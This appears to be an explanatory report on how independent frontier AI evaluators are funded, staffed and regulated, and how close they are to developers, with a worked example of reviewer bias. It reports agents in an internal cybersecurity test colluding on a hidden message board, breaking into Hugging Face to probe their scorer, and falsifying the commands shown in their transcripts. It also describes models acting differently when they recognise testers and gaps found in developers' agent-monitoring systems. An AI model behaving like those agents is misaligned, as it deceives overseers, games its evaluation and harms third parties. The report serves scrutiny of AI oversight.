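The same examiners may have been better than their colleagues at the rest of their work. Excluding patents granted to likely employers, those granted by examiners who later left for law firms received roughly 6 to 9 percent more citations. At face value, the citation figures imply that a future employer would have to receive around 30 percent of an examiner's grants before the loss on those patents canceled the gain on the rest. This rough calculation ignores the favors to neighboring firms and the good applications that examiners wrongly refused. The researchers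 are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the comparison between examiners.

Findings on other reviewers differ about how much harm the prospect of a job does. In Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary, earlier research on bank examiners tended to find no sign of capture, and law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hired its tougher lawyers, so a reputation for strictness can evidently help someone get hired. Credit analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined, but the effect was modest.

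Whether the prospect of a later job makes a reviewer stricter or more lenient may depend on what the next employer wants. A law firm that wants an expert opponent has reason to hire a strict regulator, while a firm that files applications every week may prefer someone who has been easy to deal with. AI evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people, so it matters whether developers reward strictness or leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that cooling-off periods may not be the answer, because restricting later jobs could discourage talented people from becoming examiners or reduce examiners' effort.

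### How much bias is too much? An invented example

These studies measured bias and expertise in citations and grant rates, which don't translate directly into missed faults in an AI system. The following example uses invented percentages only to illustrate how a reviewer's bias and expertise combine.

Suppose an AI system has 100 serious faults, and a specialist finds 90 while a generalist finds 60. The generalist reports everything, but the specialist has ties to the developer and omits some findings or softens them until nobody acts on them. If the specialist omits or softens a third of the 90, that leaves 60, and the two reviewers are equally useful. Below a third, the specialist is still the better choice. In general, the break-even share is 1 − (generalist's detection rate / specialist's detection rate), which here is 1 − 60/90, or one third.

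The specialist's margin depends on the skill gap. If the generalist could find 80 faults, the specialist would lose the advantage after withholding 11 percent of their own findings. If the generalist also withheld a tenth of what they found, the specialist could withhold up to 40 percent and still report as many faults.

Counting all faults equally also favors the specialist, because a biased reviewer is most likely to withhold the findings that would hurt the developer most. Suppose 10 of the 100 faults are serious, each five times as harmful as an ordinary one, and both reviewers find serious and ordinary faults at their usual rates. The specialist finds 9 serious faults and 81 ordinary ones, but reports only the ordinary ones. The generalist reports 6 serious faults and 54 ordinary ones, which are together as harmful as 84 ordinary faults. The generalist's report is now slightly more useful,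 even though the specialist withheld only a tenth of their findings.

Honest specialists can still share a blind spot. They may have trained in the same places and learned to look for the same things, so a second specialist may add little. Suppose two specialists each independently find 90 percent of the faults they know to look for and none of the others, while a generalist finds 60 percent of both kinds. Each pair, whether two specialists or a specialist and a generalist, reports every fault that either member finds.

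Among the faults the specialists look for, both miss a given fault only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent of the time, so together they find 99 percent. A specialist and a generalist both miss 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percent, and find 96 percent. The specialists are slightly ahead here, but only the generalist can find anything outside their view. If 20 percent of all faults lie there, the totals are:

- Two specialists: 0.8 × 99 percent, or about 79 percent.
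- One specialist and one generalist: 0.8 × 96 percent + 0.2 × 60 percent, or about 89 percent.

The mixed pair moves ahead once about 5 percent of faults lie outside the specialists' view. This threshold is low because the second specialist mostly repeats the first one's work. It changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Share of faults outside the specialists' view at which the mixed pair moves ahead |
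|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Generalist finds only 30% of the faults outside the specialists' view | 9% |
| Generalist finds no fault within the specialists' view that the specialist partner missed | 13% |
| Both specialists miss exactly the same faults | Always ahead |

A specialist and a generalist would do worse than two specialists if the generalist couldn't find any of the problems that specialists miss, however large the share of such problems. A second specialist from a different background might do better than the generalist by covering the first specialist's blind spot with more skill.

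Blind spots also reduce the amount of bias needed to cancel a lone specialist's advantage over a generalist. If the specialist cannot see 20 percent of faults, they find 72 of the 100 rather than 90, and withholding just a sixth of the 72 makes them no better than the generalist.

Shared loyalty has much the same effect as a shared blind spot. Suppose two specialists can see every kind of fault, but both keep quiet about the same third because they have the same friends at the developer. Together they report 66 percent of all faults, while the mixed pair reports 84 percent.

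The example also assumes that the pair keeps one reviewer's finding when the other disagrees. Some evidence from grant review is encouraging. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing a critical one than to raise it after seeing a favorable one. But lowering a score is easier than deciding whether a reported fault is real. A confident specialist might talk a generalist out of a correct finding, or the pair might lose it by averaging their opinions.

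The example also leaves out false alarms. A generalist who reports 60 real faults and 200 imaginary ones may be less useful than a specialist who withholds half of what they find, because somebody has to check every claim. The example also assumes that both reviewers cost the same and have equal access to the system.

An oversight body could estimate some of these numbers by planting known faults in a test system and counting how many each reviewer found. Comparing reviewers' working notes with their final reports would give some idea of what they left out, if they had written it in their notes. The size of the blind spot would be much harder to estimate, because people can only plant the kinds of faults they have already thought of.

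## Who evaluates frontier AI now, and how close are they to the developers?

Nobody has measured how many faults AI evaluators miss or leave out of their reports. Their ties to developers are easier to trace, because several name their funders and publish their conflict-of-interest rules and some of the terms on which developers give them access. Six organizations illustrate the range at the end of 2026. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI are private, while UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies.

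| Evaluator | Main work | Who pays | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI agents, reviews developers' risk reports, investigates incidents | Donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Negotiates access; developers can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them | Favors fair payment for evaluators | Negotiates access |
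| Transluce | Studies models' behavior, investigates incidents, builds analysis software | Nonprofit that takes donations | Publishes its own research |
| AVERI | Designs methods and standards for audits | Donors | Doesn't test models itself |
| UK AISI | Tests dangerous capabilities and safeguards | UK taxpayers | Mostly voluntary access; publishes some results |
| CAISI | Tests capabilities and security risks | US taxpayers | Mostly voluntary access; publishes some results |

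METR studies AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and asks whether developers are on track to lose control of them. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from frontier developers' employees, though it makes heavy use of free credits for running the companies' models. Its donors include UK AISI, another evaluator. METR reported in its *Updates* that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

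Apollo Research takes a different view of payment in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Fees would make an evaluator less dependent on donors who share its outlook, but they might also make it worry about losing customers.

According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that has written AEF-1, a standard for their working conditions. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

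The two government bodies don't need donors, but they answer to politicians who also want AI companies to invest in their countries. UK AISI says it does not aim to declare any system safe. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which described it in 2025 as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. CAISI has tested Chinese models without needing their developers' permission, because anyone can download them.

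### Money, staff and access

Free credits are the clearest financial tie. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. That is just over 0.5% of the money METR had just raised, so METR could probably have paid for the credits itself, but it could not have bought the more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts that OpenAI shared.

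People move between developers and evaluators in both directions. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and says METR competes with developers for staff who understand the latest safety research. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently joined METR. The patent examiners in Tabakovic and Wollmann's study favored firms they would later join, so moves from evaluators to developers may deserve more attention than moves the other way.

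Evaluators' equity ties to developers are mostly indirect. METR doesn't accept money from developers, but some of its donors may own shares in them. For example, METR lists funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

Dependence on access probably matters more than any of these, because METR has described how it affects what gets published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

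The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some reports for approval. But any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

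METR said that its need for good relationships with companies affected smaller decisions too. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful evaluator might leave out weak claims about any company, but by METR's own account, these relationships influenced the report without changing its conclusions.

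Outsiders can't see every tie between evaluators and developers. METR's staff sort information into six levels of sensitivity under a confidentiality policy that covers funding and relationships with developers as well as access to models (METR, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer would not share an unreleased model with an evaluator who might leak it. But it also means the public has to trust METR to disclose its own conflicts of interest.

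### The dispute over the Hugging Face investigation

Personal ties became a public issue in September 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face report. At the time, companies were waiting for legislation or for the White House to go beyond its voluntary framework, and several groups hoped to become the accepted outside evaluators. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies.

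One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has focused much of its effort on AI risks. METR said that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

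METR's reply covers money and the date of the appointment, but not when OpenAI first approached Christiano or his older connections to OpenAI and METR. He used to work at OpenAI, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. These connections are good reasons for disclosure, and perhaps for choosing a different investigator, but they are not evidence that anyone changed a finding.

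Bass (2026) claimed in a post on X that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll." Bass argued that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success because the foundation Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and is the main funder of the organizations around METR. METR's published list of donors doesn't include Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete and mentions pooled funds without naming their contributors. Even if Bass is right about where the money comes from, a donation from a shareholder is not a payment from the company. It could give METR a motive for bias, but it wouldn't show that METR had gone easy on Anthropic.

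In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper the Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleged that effective altruists had coordinated a network of political committees, charities and research groups to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. People who share a political goal may well coordinate, but that is little evidence of whether a particular test result is correct.

The critics suspect evaluators of two opposite biases. Someone married to an OpenAI board member might be too lenient toward OpenAI, while someone whose movement wants a slowdown might exaggerate the danger. An alarming report is some evidence against leniency, but not against exaggeration. Testing for leniency would require seeing what the investigators left out. One could test for exaggeration by giving the same transcripts to reviewers with no connection to the movement and comparing their conclusions.

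There won't be enough data to settle either question statistically soon. Tabakovic and Wollmann had over a million patent applications to work with. METR's list of updates for 2026 includes six reviews or evaluations of Anthropic's work and two of OpenAI's, and its home page adds the Hugging Face investigation and an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Ten reports on different subjects, under different terms, are far too few to reveal a pattern, though they do show that METR has reviewed both companies more than once. Anthropic's larger share could mean that it is closer to METR or only that it is more willing to let outsiders examine its work.

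### What the specialists found

The Hugging Face report is the best evidence for using specialists who are close to the industry. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their test, but many believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also found that some agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run.

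An outsider could not have reached these conclusions from public information, because they depended on the agents' private reasoning and on knowing enough about AI testing to understand why an agent that already had the answer would keep looking for a way to hide how it got it. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. After they noticed gaps in their data and raised questions, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

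In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found that OpenAI's own published account of the incident mostly confirmed what people already knew, and that METR's was far more revealing. This is one blogger's opinion, and he has long worried about the dangers of AI. But the contents of METR's report are hard to reconcile with the idea that the investigators were protecting OpenAI. OpenAI also reviewed the draft and had good reason to correct exaggerations, which is some evidence that the report did not exaggerate.

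OpenAI still limited what the investigators could see and say. It chose the dates they could examine, and those dates excluded a later compromise of its own infrastructure. It could redact any non-public information, and it allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had over a hundred. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. The investigators wrote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

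METR has done similar work on the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. In March, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. None of them seriously undermined the main claims in the Anthropic risk report describing the system.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of testing at OpenAI by the same METR researcher and a colleague from Redwood. They had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitoring system settings, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They too found gaps. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR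 has not checked the fixes.

These cases show what people with expertise and access can find, but not that the personal ties were necessary. A university computer scientist with no friends at OpenAI might have done equally well with the same transcripts, although OpenAI might have been less willing to share them.

### Evaluators need people inside

This work needed more than documents. The monitoring exercise at Anthropic began because an employee proposed it, and the one at OpenAI relied on interviews. Evaluators therefore depend on developers' staff feeling free to talk.

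On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

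Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. A developer may legitimately punish people for mishandling secrets, even when they shared them with an evaluator. But if employees don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator, it is safest for them to say less, and this could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The best evidence would be whether staff became less forthcoming with METR after October, which METR can judge better than outsiders can.

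The case also complicates the worry that evaluators will go easy on a future employer. Korbak had worked at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo before they joined OpenAI. Both came into conflict with the company, and Korbak says the conflict was partly about openness with an evaluator. These are only two people, but their experience suggests that evaluators can keep their habits after moving to a developer.

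### Does evaluation help the public or the developers?

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht supports evaluation but thinks the field has made itself politically vulnerable. He wrote when OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was current, so readers can compare his four criticisms with later events.

His first criticism is that the same donors often fund both evaluators and groups that lobby governments to require evaluations. He expected opponents to cite these links in their attacks, and Bass and Wang have since done so. He wanted evaluators to become ordinary businesses, less attached to a cause and hired by people with no stake in the evaluation industry. This would answer Wang's complaint, but the need to win contracts would create other temptations.

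Leicht also argued that the market rewards dramatic findings about what a model can do. Journalists like them, and developers can use them to advertise how powerful their products are. He wanted more attention to what models are likely to do without encouragement. METR moved in that direction in its report on the four companies by assessing whether agents had a motive to misbehave as well as the ability.

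He is also concerned that people interpret the same result in opposite ways. If a model does something dangerous in a test, those who were already worried see proof of danger, while skeptics reply that the testers set it up. The Hugging Face incident is harder to dismiss, because agents joined the attack while recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. But skeptics can still blame the test, since it was a hacking test and many of the agents had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

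Leicht's last criticism is that publishing alarming results and then releasing the model anyway leads everyone to ignore such results. He suggested turning each evaluation into a clear recommendation, ranging from release without limits to no release. METR's monitoring reviews did lead both Anthropic and OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. But these cases don't fully answer his criticism, because fixing a flaw costs a developer much less than delaying a product.

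Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI go further and argue that evaluation does more harm than good. They say that evaluations make sense only if the law stops developers from releasing dangerous systems, and that evaluators have drawn talent and money away from the effort to pass such laws. They also object that voluntary evaluation lets developers carry on until an outsider shows that a system is dangerous, when developers should have to show that it is safe.

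The point about the burden of proof fairly describes voluntary testing, because evaluators can demonstrate a danger but can't rule one out. It is less clear that evaluation has delayed regulation. Some laws on frontier AI now exist, and a legislator can more easily require outside testing if people already know how to do it. The United States didn't require drugmakers to prove that their products worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and it gave the job of judging that proof to an agency that had been reviewing drugs for decades. This history shows that testing can come before strict rules, but not that it brings them about.

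### Is this capture?

Research on the capture of AI policy mostly concerns governments, but it offers some help in judging evaluators. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so influence alone does not count as capture. In early 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not believe industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence industry had.

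Interviewees named agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Academic capture came up in ten, and cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people they admire, came up in seven. OpenAI did something close to agenda-setting in evaluation when it decided which dates the Hugging Face investigators could examine. Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, whereas Bass accuses Anthropic of using alarm about AI to seek regulation that suits it. The evidence on METR meets half of Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, because developers have clearly influenced its reports but nobody has shown that the public was worse off as a result.

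In a larger and more pessimistic study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 27 ways in which AI companies can capture regulation, then looked for them in 100 news articles published between 2023 and 2025. They counted 249 instances and concluded that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency. Ten were revolving-door cases, in which officials took conflicting jobs in companies or company employees took conflicting jobs in government. Six were in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France.

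The counts show how often journalists described such behavior, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from a collection that experts had compiled, but in 3 percent of the 75 from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent of the same two groups. Two people read each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanisms in common in 35.

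The study's definition is also very broad. The most common mechanisms included ignoring existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't necessarily biased anyone who reviews it. The study is more useful as a checklist of ways to gain influence than as evidence that any particular evaluator has been captured.

### Can evaluators keep up?

Even an evaluator with no ties to developers would struggle to keep pace with them. Some testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection to the model, which limits how many questions they can ask. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan blames these problems on access being voluntary. If he is right, the shortage of time is partly another effect of evaluators' dependence on developers.

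Good tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious, undisclosed software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

Models can also behave differently when they recognize a tester. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behavior depending on who they thought the user was. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the user worked at an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the user, but that newer models' reasoning no longer does.

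Testing a model just before release may also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so an evaluator who waited until just before release would have missed it.

This single incident left Wijk and colleagues with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They spent the equivalent of roughly $300 in credits on each, although some of the credits went toward experiments. Three people could not read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, calls this a paradox because investigating powerful AI may require relying on AI.

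The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI analyst that summarized the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too serious. The investigators found no sign that either analyst was deliberately covering for the agent, but they noticed the problem only because they examined the case themselves.

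## What do laws and agreements require of AI auditors?

Most evaluators work on terms they negotiate with each developer, but governments have started asking for outside review through a White House agreement, a few state laws and the European Union's AI rules. Any such arrangement has to specify who may review a developer, what expertise the reviewer needs, how independent the reviewer must be, and who checks the reviewer.

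### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that asks companies training and deploying frontier models to set up four layers of control:

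1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
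4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these groups and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Large companies handle their accounts in much the same way. Managers keep the books, internal auditors test the controls, an outside firm audits the results, and a committee of the board receives the reports. An outside reviewer in this position mainly judges controls others designed. The reviewer could truthfully report that every control works even if the company has overlooked a danger that none of them covers.

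The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

It also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still calls the accord nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of the six companies agreed to do:

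| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the controls it will assess, which is a little odd. An auditor that arrives early can criticize the plans while they are still easy to change, but if it helps to write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

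The September text allowed either an auditor or an evaluator, while the December list mentions only an auditor. This may be shorthand, but taken literally it could exclude METR, which accepts no money from AI companies and so can't be "hired" in the usual sense.

### What the accord leaves undefined

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from rules that favored accredited auditors. This is more a reason for caution about Desai's remedies than about the missing definitions, which readers can check for in the two-page accord.

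Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to examine only a few controls and then issues a favorable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. The problem would be worse if the firm had also helped design the controls. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business relationships before they start, use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and state what they did not examine.

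Desai thinks a review needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals from firms like Schellman, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. In Desai's view, neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Desai points to a joint product from the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, and a company called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as data security, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. An examination of agents for ordinary business use may not reveal much about whether a frontier model could help somebody make a weapon, but the combination of skills could be a useful precedent.

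The AI Evaluator Forum had already proposed stricter terms eleven days before the accord, in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on all frontier AI companies to embed outside evaluators. The organizations they choose should not:

- be owned or governed by a frontier AI company
- do other significant business with one
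- accept any payment or reward that depends on what they find.

The letter also asks for full editorial control. It says each company should bring in several organizations with deep technical expertise in different risks, and let them disagree publicly with one another or with the company's staff. These terms are much clearer than the accord's, but they are not binding. The forum's members also stand to gain if developers adopt them. Schellman's chief executive and the evaluators each recommend qualifications that their own side already has.

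### Reviewers named so far

Anthropic named its reviewers in October, before the December deadline was set. It said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, the platform OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

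Accenture is harder to classify as a specialist or a generalist than the two nonprofits. It is a large general consultancy, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. A generalist firm can evidently supply specialist reviewers if it owns a specialist business.

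Whether Accenture is independent depends on the definition. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they review. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it hardly depends on Anthropic, even though each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. But the two have been partners since December 2025 in bringing Claude to Accenture's business customers. The forum's definition could disqualify Accenture if that partnership counts as significant business. The accord gives no way to choose between the two definitions.

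METR would pass the forum's tests on ownership and payment more easily. The personal ties between its staff and developers would fall under the letter's vaguer request that evaluators disclose and reduce possible conflicts of interest.

Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation has no standards yet for what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it, and no settled funding system. Unless the companies agree on standards, the auditors they hire by December 31 will have to negotiate these points in each contract.

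### State laws

Illinois has made annual independent audits a legal requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Much of the act follows earlier laws in California and New York, which require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents but don't require an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, calls the Illinois act the first in the United States to require one.

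Before the governor signed the Illinois bill, MS Law Group expected most of its practical requirements to begin by 2028. The accord's auditors could therefore be at work well before Illinois requires any developer to hire one. The group describes the law as deliberately narrow, covering only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Illinois's AI safety act requires developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with it, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer chooses the auditor. Much of the act concerns a safety framework that each developer must write, publish and follow. The framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity and governance, its use of outside evaluations, and the risks from using its own models internally (LegiScan,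 *IL SB0315*).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This is a real change, but auditors still check compliance partly against promises that the developer wrote. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to run three specific tests every month than a promise to test appropriately.

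The skills an auditor needs depend on which of a company's promises the auditor is checking. A lawyer or an accountant can find out whether the company published its framework and updated it on time. Judging whether a safeguard stops a model from helping with a cyberattack takes technical skill. An assurance firm could probably do much of an Illinois audit alone, but it would need technical help with the parts that matter most for safety.

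The act also sets rules for accessing, keeping and publishing the audit results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Published results give outsiders some chance of noticing a poor audit. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. One bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry and bars anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Another, SB 813, asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, which would inspect a developer's internal systems. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supplied witnesses for hearings on the two bills, describes them as complementary. The registry's usefulness will depend partly on the standards set under SB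 813.

The people who join the groups that write audit standards may have a lot of influence over the result. Developers and auditing firms know a great deal about the subject and have the most direct stake in the standards. Because one set of standards will apply to every audit, helping to write it would give them an opportunity to influence all audits.

Virginia's legislature passed HB 797, which requires a state technology commission to study licensing for third-party AI auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

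The coalition compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. But Andersen's reputation suffered because Enron failed and investigators examined Enron's books. An AI auditor could approve weak safeguards for years without anyone finding out, so fear for its reputation may restrain it less than it restrains an accounting firm.

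### The European Union

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission selects members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, and they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Members must publish a declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone in this work. The AI Office must prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

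Requiring independence from every provider is much stricter than requiring it only from the company under review. For instance, a Google engineer couldn't join the panel to judge an OpenAI model. The rule guards against bias from rivalry as well as favoritism, but it also excludes many of the people who know the most about current models.

The panel can warn the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so. Developers have no say in which experts it appoints. The experts help establish the facts, and the Commission decides how to respond.

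The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks developers to have qualified independent external evaluators test these models in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk under study, as well as skill and experience in testing models, so experience in checking internal controls would not be enough.

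The Code lets a developer skip external testing if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 working days is one way to search. The second exception is realistic, because there are few evaluators and some risks require rare skills. It might also excuse a developer whose terms were so unattractive that nobody applied. A developer without an external evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

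Developers must tell the AI Office why they chose a particular evaluator, or why they had none, so that the Office can question the choice. Under the Code, developers should also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including the models' written reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith under the Code's terms.

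OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains these terms. Meta has promised the White House an outside auditor but refused to sign the Code, so it has not accepted the Commission's more detailed terms. It still has to comply with the AI Act in some other way.

### Proposals for a federal regulator and an industry body

Three proposals in the US Congress would rely more on government reviewers, though none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up evaluations and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already tests models. All three would let the regulator block dangerous models.

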